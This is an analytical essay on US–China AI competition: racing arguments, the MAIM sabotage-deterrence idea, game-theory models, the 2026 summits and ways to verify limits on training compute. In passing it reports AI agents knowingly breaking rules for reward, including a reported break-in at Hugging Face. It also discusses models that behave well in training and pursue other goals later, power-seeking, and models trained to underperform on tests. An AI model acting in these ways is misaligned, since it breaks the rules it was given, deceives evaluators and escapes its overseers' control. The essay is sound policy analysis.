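The heads of Chinese laboratories talk more openly than officials about self-improving AI. According to jacquesthibs, Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". These statements resemble OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher. Z.AI also has an incentive to sound ambitious because it competes for investors and engineers.

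They rarely say publicly what would happen next. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone who believes this would expect self-improving AI to produce very good assistants and robots, and would see little reason to fear that people might lose control of it. In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026), technology commentator Michael Parekh notes that American laboratory leaders have published a series of essays on what could go wrong with AI, and he finds no Chinese equivalent.

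Chinese executives' silence about AI escaping human control is weak evidence of what they believe, because a warning might invite questions from the government about their own companies' models. American executives have more reason to speak, since dramatic essays can attract investors and talented employees and support the kind of regulation that a large company can afford. The *Qiushi* essay may soon allow a fairer comparison of what executives in the two countries say, because Chinese executives who share its concerns can now say so safely.

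### The two governments compared

| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence expected? | Officials say "super intelligence" is here, in the broad sense, and rarely discuss AI beyond any human | Official plans concern general AI and its uses, but a leading Party journal treats an intelligence explosion as possible |
| Is it feared? | Officials mainly fear that foreigners will use American models for hacking | Officials fear disorder and dependence on foreigners, and some now warn of losing control |
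| Who should control it? | American companies, with the president able to intervene | The Party, with companies doing most of the research |

Neither government has publicly committed to a date or a plan for superintelligence in the older sense. American officials are probably more familiar with the idea, because the companies that take it most seriously are American and lobby them constantly. But Sacks, Sanders and Amodei have all heard the same arguments and still want very different policies.

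Both governments have so far acted on their fears about AI only when the danger was specific and present. Washington acted on a report about software flaws, and Beijing regulates what chatbots tell the public. A possible loss of control is harder to act on, because officials would have to impose definite burdens now to prevent a disaster that may never happen, while worrying that the other country would continue developing AI.

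Both governments insist on keeping control of frontier AI within their own country. Trump rejects global control outright, while Beijing is much friendlier to international institutions but has given no sign that it would let one overrule the Party. They differ more over who should hold that control domestically. An American company can refuse the Pentagon, win in court and lobby Congress for a law that limits the president. No Chinese laboratory could openly do the same. Beijing can therefore stop a dangerous project more easily, provided that the leadership recognises the danger, but if the leadership wants the project, it is harder for anyone else to stop it.

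Neither Washington nor Beijing yet requires anyone to report models that laboratories use only privately. The American scheme of 2 June applies once a developer prepares a release, and the Chinese registration rules apply once a company offers a service to the public. The most consequential models could therefore go unreported if they are the ones that laboratories use privately to build their successors.

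## Decisive advantage, deterrence and the case for racing

The last premise in the argument for racing is that falling behind would be worse than the dangers of the race, which include war and loss of control over AI. This premise is strongest if the first country to build superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far more capable than any human, could permanently dominate every other country. Nobody can rule this out, but such dominance would require much more than having models a few months ahead of everyone else's.

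### What a decisive advantage would require

A decisive strategic advantage is one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". They think AI development would be a race in the strict sense only if it offered such an advantage, because otherwise there is no finish line and a country that falls behind can still catch up.

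An ordinary lead is much weaker than a decisive advantage. A country with better aircraft may win more battles, but its rivals can build more air defences, find allies or threaten nuclear retaliation. Even a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon may not be decisive. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", which is superiority in conflicts that stay below nuclear war.

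Amadori and colleagues describe how believers in a decisive advantage expect it to come about. AI automates AI research, the leader's gap grows until nobody can close it, and the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that neutralise every opponent cheaply. For this to work, at least five things would have to be true:

1. The leader's AI gets far ahead of everyone else's.
2. Rivals fail to steal it, copy it or disrupt the project in time.
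3. The leader turns its AI's ideas into working weapons before rivals catch up.
4. Those weapons disable the rivals' nuclear forces at a cost the leader will accept.
5. The leader keeps control of its own AI.

Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of a decisive advantage at 33%. At 50% each, the chance is 3%. Even a 3% chance of permanent domination by another state would deserve attention, but it would justify taking much smaller risks than a 33% chance would.

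The size of a country's lead in AI matters more than whether it crosses a particular threshold first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If progress is this gradual, no single breakthrough is decisive, and the leader has to get many levels ahead while its rivals copy, steal and sabotage. AI that speeds up AI research could produce such a gap even if the lead in months stayed the same, because each month would bring more progress.

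### Aschenbrenner's case for a two-year lead

The best-known case for racing is *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He compares the effect of superintelligence to that of the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 in a 100-hour ground war.

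Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap he sees between the two sides in the Gulf War. A six-month lead, about the current US lead in released models, would equal five years.

The Gulf War shows that better technology can defeat a large army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them. A country two years ahead in AI would at first have only better designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply quickly and that swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage a rival's nuclear forces. Both predictions go far beyond what armies can do today.

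His argument about safety does not depend on robot factories. He expects that developers may have to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control superhuman AI. A country with a two-month lead would lose it by pausing that long, while one with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unrealistic while the race is close. The superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. If both had agreed to have none, a few secret warheads would have given one side a huge advantage. He thinks limits on AI would be unstable in the same way. He therefore argues that the United States should wait until it is clearly winning, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.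 In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI.

The plan's weak point is its promise, which by Aschenbrenner's own account the United States would be strong enough to break without consequences. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have good reason to act before America reached that position. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes Washington would use its lead to work on safety, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject. Lawfare noted in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

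### The Manhattan Project proposal

The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This is the plainest official statement that the United States should race. Unlike Anthropic's proposals, which mostly aim to slow China down, the recommendation focuses on building faster at home.

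The comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project is misleading in some ways. The Manhattan Project was secret, its product was a weapon, and its leaders feared a German bomb programme that turned out to be far behind. An AGI project today would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and it would build on technology that private companies already sell around the world. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea of such a project mainly because rivals would intervene if the United States openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but could not stop it.

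The Commission's proposal also assumes that China is racing towards the same goal or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story that China is racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and companies associated with the United States. They point out that a government determined to race would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. China is investing in AGI, but this does not show that Beijing has made it a national priority comparable to nuclear weapons.

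### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* paper sets out two futures and says the outcome depends on whether Washington tightens chip controls, acts against distillation and promotes American AI.

| | Commanding American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models in 2028 | 12 to 24 months behind and falling further back | A few months behind |
| World market | American AI runs the global economy, and Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
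| Cyber operations | Democracies repair their systems and shut Chinese hackers out | Chinese hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure |
| Rules for AI | Democracies write them | Authoritarian states help shape them |

In the first scenario, China would not match a 2028 American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks this would give democracies time to set rules and would make Beijing more willing to discuss safety. In the second scenario, competition would discourage safety tests and regulation.

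The second scenario is close to the present one, since Chinese models are only about six months behind. Anthropic offers little direct evidence that a longer lead would make American companies more careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American companies lead, but they don't show that a longer lead would improve safety, because the American companies achieved their better results while competing closely with China and with each other.

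Competition among American companies is the main obstacle to Anthropic's plan. OpenAI needed only weeks to match the first version of Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be weeks or months apart, and each would lose customers by waiting. A long national lead would let the government impose a delay on all of them without helping China, but it would not by itself make any of them delay. But OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in July 2026 used up less than a tenth of a six-month lead, so companies can pause briefly even now.

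Jeffrey Ding's critique in ChinAI questions seven of the paper's assumptions. He doubts that armies could adopt new AI within weeks, and he objects to the paper's 2028 deadline. He has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and he thinks the constant urgency serves to win support for Anthropic's policies. More importantly, he argues that a later date would change the best policy, because the downsides of chip controls grow with time.

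Ding also rejects the idea that only two futures are possible. He compares the belief that Chinese AI would spread authoritarian rule with the earlier American belief that the internet would spread democracy. That did not happen in China, Russia or Iran, and he doubts that Chinese technology would make free countries repressive. He also disputes that China would be better than the United States at putting equally good models to military use, because he finds that China lags in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the armed forces.

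Ding is not convinced that a large American lead improves safety. He cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which adding competing teams sometimes increases the danger and sometimes reduces it. That result concerns the number of teams, not the length of the lead, so it supports him only weakly. His stronger argument is that tighter chip controls, which Anthropic wants, could undermine the co-operation on safety that it also wants. For example, one way to verify an agreement might be to build monitoring into the chips, which China would have to accept.

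### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to stop each other from reaching a decisive advantage at all. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote, so two of the three had business interests in AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The reasoning has four steps:

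1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals will therefore not wait for such a project to succeed.
3. They can disable it beforehand, because it depends on vulnerable data centres, power supplies and people.
4. Since every state knows this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

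Sabotage could start with espionage and corrupted training data, so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody knows why. If that failed, a rival could openly hack a data centre's power or cooling systems, and eventually fire missiles at it. A state could try to protect its chips by building data centres underground, but this would take extra years and a lot of money, and the data centres would still depend on staff and suppliers whom a rival could recruit.

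The threat applies to bids for dominance, not to ordinary AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear which projects would provoke which responses, and to allow inspections, so that no state attacks by mistake. They prefer deterrence to a voluntary moratorium because each state would enforce deterrence in its own interest.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points to unclear red lines, limited visibility, difficulty identifying the attacker and uncertainty about retaliation. MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction through AI, says in *Refining MAIM* that the proposal describes the strategic situation correctly, but it also finds the red lines unclear and doubts that the threats are credible.

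Even an outsider with access to a company's data may struggle to tell whether the company has crossed a red line, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's progress shows. A foreign government would know much less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal underestimates this difficulty.

Poor intelligence about a rival's AI projects could lead a state to attack harmless ones. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of crossing the red line in a given year. Its opponent's spies would detect a real crossing 90% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Correct alarms would then occur in 4.5% of years and false ones in 9.5%, so about two thirds of all alarms would be false.

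Dispersing a project's compute would make it harder to sabotage. If the project used ten data centres and each attack had an 80% chance of success, the attacker would have only an 11% chance of disabling all ten. But the attacker may not need to disable them all. Destroying 80% of the compute would leave the project with a fifth of what it had. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would set the project back about eight months, which is longer than the current American lead. Hackers or insiders could also sabotage the project by corrupting the model, without destroying any chips.

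In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage even without a theory of deterrence, and the right measures could make the resulting standoff more stable. Clear rules would help define red lines, and inspections would help states see what their rivals are developing. But governments that distrust each other enough to threaten data centres may not agree to either measure, and without them the threat of sabotage could increase the danger of war.

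Whether or not MAIM is stable, it weakens the case for racing. If a country's rivals become more likely to attack as it approaches a decisive advantage, winning is less likely and more dangerous than Aschenbrenner suggests.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers of a race, one of which is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and the United States could push a reluctant China into a serious effort. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could become a formidable competitor. By his estimate, China built roughly as much new generating capacity in ten years as the entire United States has. American progress also helps China as long as Chinese spies can steal it, so racing without better security might shorten the American lead.

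The danger of war comes partly from the fear of falling behind, which has sometimes led states to attack a rising rival before it became too strong. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might alarm leaders just as much. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

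Loss of control is the danger that earlier arms races did not have. Developers reward a model for its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a model may behave well in training and pursue something else later. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI agents already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Those agents were far from superintelligent, and people stopped them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

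People who favour racing often reply that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to use as researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree but give two reasons why speed is still harmful. First, if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Second, much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer who feels unable to stop.

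Solving the control problem would not remove every danger either. An obedient superintelligence could help a small group seize power, and even well-behaved AI could gradually take over so many decisions that people could no longer take them back. Four of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list would remain, including preventive war. If these four were independent and each had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 11%.

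### When racing pays and when restraint does

Critics of a moratorium say that each country gains by racing, whatever the other does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that this is true only if losing control of AI would not be too harmful. Two of the co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. A third, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote two other papers against racing, one with Rendall's team and one with Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the three papers are not independent.

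A simpler game than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how the argument works. The United States and China each choose to race or to show restraint. Each side's payoff is 10 if it wins, −10 if its rival wins, 0 if both show restraint, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race and 10% if only one does. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and the payoffs for winning and losing apply only if there is no catastrophe.

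If the United States races alone, it has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of catastrophe:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × *C* = 9 − 0.1*C*

If only China races, the United States gets −9 − 0.1*C*. If both race, each has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing and a 20% chance of catastrophe:

0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × *C* = −0.2*C*

| American and Chinese choices | Payoff to the United States | If *C* is 50 | If *C* is 100 |
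|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the United States races | 9 − 0.1*C* | 4 | −1 |
| Only China races | −9 − 0.1*C* | −14 | −19 |
| Both race | −0.2*C* | −10 | −20 |

If *C* is 50, the United States should race when China shows restraint, because its payoff is 4 rather than 0. It should also race when China races, because its payoff is −10 rather than −14. The same reasoning applies to China, so both race and get −10, although both would get 0 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is 100, restraint is the better choice whatever the other country does. Racing and restraint have equal payoffs when *C* is 90, because 9 − 0.1*C* then equals 0 and −0.2*C* equals −9 − 0.1*C*.

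People disagree about nearly all of these inputs, and small changes can move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the game | Restraint pays against a restrained rival if *C* is above | Restraint pays against a racing rival if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Winning gains 2 and losing costs 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Chance of catastrophe is 4% if both race and 2% if one does | 490 | 490 |
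| Chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race and 10% if one does | 90 | 180 |
| Chance of catastrophe is 10% if either or both race | 90 | No value is high enough |

A prize of 2 represents an ordinary lead rather than a decisive advantage. People who doubt that AI will let one country dominate the rest therefore have less reason to race, even if they are only moderately worried about catastrophe, while those who think developers can probably control superintelligence have much more.

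The last row represents a common argument for racing, that if China is going to build superintelligence anyway, American restraint prevents nothing. The game also treats both countries as equally careful. If a Chinese project were more likely to end in catastrophe than an American one, as Anthropic's safety figures might suggest, racing would look better for the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object to the assumption that neither side's choice affects the other's. If American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, restraint can be the better choice even when *C* is 50. Suppose China races with probability *r* if the United States does and with probability *q* if it doesn't. Racing is then worth 4 − 14*r* to the United States and restraint −14*q*, so restraint is better if *r* − *q* is more than 4/14, or about 29 percentage points. For example, if China would certainly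 race against a racing America but would have less than a 71% chance of racing against a restrained one, the United States should hold back. Evidence on whether China is already racing is therefore very important.

### The model by Roussel and colleagues

Roussel and colleagues allow one country to be ahead. If both sides choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*))

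where *Δ* is its lead in capability and *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A country that races against one that pauses improves its chances, but if it wins there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base the 15% on expert surveys, including one in which at least 38% of researchers saw a 10% chance or more of extremely bad outcomes. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe costs *C*, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

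For two evenly matched countries with *σ* at 0.1, their formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race whatever the other does.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If *C* is above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

The middle case is a problem of trust, because both countries would rather pause together but neither wants to pause alone. Doubling *σ* lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because countries that are less sure how to win give up less by pausing.

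A longer American lead could make it safer for the United States to pause but harder to persuade China to do the same. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both countries chose the same policy. As Aschenbrenner and Anthropic hope, it could then pause even if the follower raced, and still probably win. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses, so it joins the pause only if *C* is above 3.9, compared with 1.6 if the two countries were evenly matched. The model does not account for the leader using its strength to pressure the follower.

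The model also leaves out elections, companies and other influences on governments. It assumes that the race ends once one country wins, but the loser might continue and cause a catastrophe of its own. Governments can also develop AI more carefully without pausing, an option the model does not include.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because more people now take the risk seriously. Most of their evidence on governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Opinion polls and open letters show that many citizens and scientists would give *C* a high value, but the choice to race depends on the values a few leaders in Washington and Beijing give it.

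Each leader also has to know what the other believes. If Xi feared a loss of control enough to pause but Trump thought he was bluffing, the United States would still race, and China would then race too if *C* were in the middle range. Inspections could provide some reassurance, but in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know too much about each other's progress may take more risks, because a team that can see it is only slightly behind is strongly tempted to cut corners. Inspectors would therefore do better to check that each side is keeping its promises than to reveal how close it is to winning.

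## Agreements between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Neither country has accepted any limit on the models it develops. Several American officials have announced more than Beijing has confirmed.

### Beijing, May 2026

U.S. and Chinese officials discussed AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that a planned second round of talks never took place after Trump returned to office.

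Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and described a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had found no matching American statement by the time it published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*.

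Both countries had said they would talk, but only the United States had named a subject. Terrorism is an easy subject for rivals to discuss because neither has to restrain its own army or laboratories. Seriously pursuing Bessent's aim, however, would require a lot of China, because its companies publish many models that anyone can download.

### Washington, September 2026

On 24 September, the day of the White House talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). By contrast, the Chinese account of the talks, Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Holds Talks with US President Trump* (2026), reports that Xi called for human control of AI and joint action against its misuse. It says he also called for the two countries not to put up defences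 against each other, which was probably a complaint about chip controls. Xinhua also reports that Trump called for closer co-operation on AI, which is warmer than what he wrote in his post.

Both governments then confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. These commitments appear in the White House fact sheet, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, to be concluded as soon as possible. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts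 thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The White House announced that both sides would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" in the name of the new forum, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The more important gap is that neither government announced a rule requiring it to notify the other of AI incidents. The channel allows a government to call but does not oblige it to. Stan reports that before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

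If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could make the same call, so Beijing would want records of what the agents did. The company would hesitate to hand them over because they might reveal its methods. The channel will be much more useful if the two governments agree in advance on what evidence a caller should provide.

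Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new restrictions on China's use of American chips. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppressed the technology.

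Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He said the leaders agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story in AsiaOne, 2026). These are very different commitments. A warship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

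China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. These remarks are compatible with what Trump and Bessent described but don't confirm it. Xinhua had listed the September commitments one by one, so the absence of commitments from its November account suggests that the leaders exchanged views without concluding anything formal.

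| Result | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government dialogue on AI | Bessent in May, White House in September | Foreign ministry in May, official list in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House, September | Official list, September |
| Alerts about incidents that threaten national security | Proposed before the September summit | Not in the official list |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in a November interview | Not in the official account |
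| People involved in military decisions | Bessent, in a November interview | Not in the official account |

It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange that both governments had promised. The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires in January, will compete with AI for the leaders' time. The G20's members are unlikely to reach a wider agreement there, since Washington has asked the group not to govern AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had stripped down the summit's agenda.

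### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, reprints the text in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, and says about 1,337 people signed. They included Dario Amodei, also of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Clark describes their companies as Western.

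The signatories warned that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society might then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning both technology and rules. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparation for a later slowdown, not for one now. Fortune called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped it attract signatures from people who disagree about when to slow down.

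Company leaders soon went further. The day after the statement appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. These statements are better evidence that the three men are worried than that they are willing to act, because a general slowdown would also hold back their competitors.

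Trump is not known to have replied to the employees directly. He dismissed the September call as the work of "negative forces", and his comments in Washington and Shenzhen also opposed strong controls. But the employees asked only for the means to slow down. Officials have not defined "minimum guardrails", and a definition could include some of those means.

Some elected officials are more receptive. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked the laboratories themselves to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify. Such an agreement could start sooner than a treaty, but it would leave out China unless Chinese companies joined, and American competition law restricts agreements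 between rivals to produce less.

### What a binding limit would need

A limit needs a threshold that both sides can measure. One candidate is the number of operations in a training run. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than 1% of the compute for the large model in the earlier example.

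Any fixed limit on training compute goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original value after two years to keep blocking that ability. It would also miss improvements that come from giving a finished model more time to reason. A limit on ability itself would avoid both problems, but developers could train a model to do badly on the tests, and inspectors would learn the result only after the model existed.

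The two governments would also have to count chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 hidden chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about four months. That is little more than 1% of the smuggled Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis estimates are in China, and they would need only 15 to 20 megawatts of electricity, as much as many factories use. A stricter limit of 10²⁴ operations would need an even more precise count, because 100 hidden chips could reach it in the same four months. This explains why MIRI would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would take about two years to reach that limit.

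Registered chips are easier to check. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later repeat parts of the recorded training to see whether it produces the saved weights. They would not need to check every copy, because if 1% of the copies came from forbidden work, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

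Each country would worry that the other was using the monitoring equipment to spy on it. Fudan University reports that Washington's requirement to test H200 chips in the United States has already heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A country would find it much harder to cheat if it had to defeat all six, but the researchers warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested.

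Finally, each side must be ready to punish cheating before the cheater finishes training. If a secret training run takes four months and inspectors need three to find it, the other side has one month to act. It could cut off chip supplies, resume its own training or threaten sabotage. Cutting off supplies would do little about chips already in use, and sabotage could start a war. Resuming training is the most believable threat, because the side that was cheated would want to do it anyway.

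### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A (2026) describes how the United States and China might agree to slow down. It begins with several shocks like the release of Claude Mythos, which convince the US government that AI is getting out of control. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated the plan at length, and many of their objections concerned politics more than inspection technology.

One reader called the proposal a wish-list because it assumes that Washington consistently makes good decisions, and doubted that any American politician could get both parties to accept such a deal. Another asked who would set the permitted pace of progress, and what would stop them from creating scarcity for profit. Others imagined armed agencies hunting for illegal data centres, whose targets would include innocent people. Public thresholds and a right of appeal can limit this danger, but finding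 hidden chips does require intrusive powers.

Several readers also worried that a slowdown would needlessly delay medical and economic benefits if superintelligence were not coming soon. As a compromise, one sceptic said he would support an international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or unemployment above 20%, or if it created a security threat far worse than Mythos. Conditions like these let people who disagree about the future agree in advance on what would change their minds. The economic conditions might be met too late, though. Companies adopt technology slowly, so a laboratory could automate its research well before growth reached 10%.

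The shocks of 2026 have not been enough to start Plan A. Washington suspended Fable 5 in June and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but Trump still opposed strong controls in November. The two countries could nevertheless build parts of a system now:

| Part of a limit | Possible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A ceiling on training operations, revised every year | A dependable measure of dangerous ability |
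| Counting | Registers of large data centres, checked against chip sales, satellite images and electricity use | A way to find a few thousand hidden chips |
| Inspection | Visits to registered sites, interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Proof of what chips computed that exposes no secrets and that both sides trust |
| Response | Penalties agreed in advance | Confidence that a penalty would come in time |

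These measures would detect a cheater who needed hundreds of thousands of chips, but not one who needed 10,000. They could support a limit on the largest projects, at least until better methods let smaller projects match them.

### Whether a lead helps or hurts negotiations

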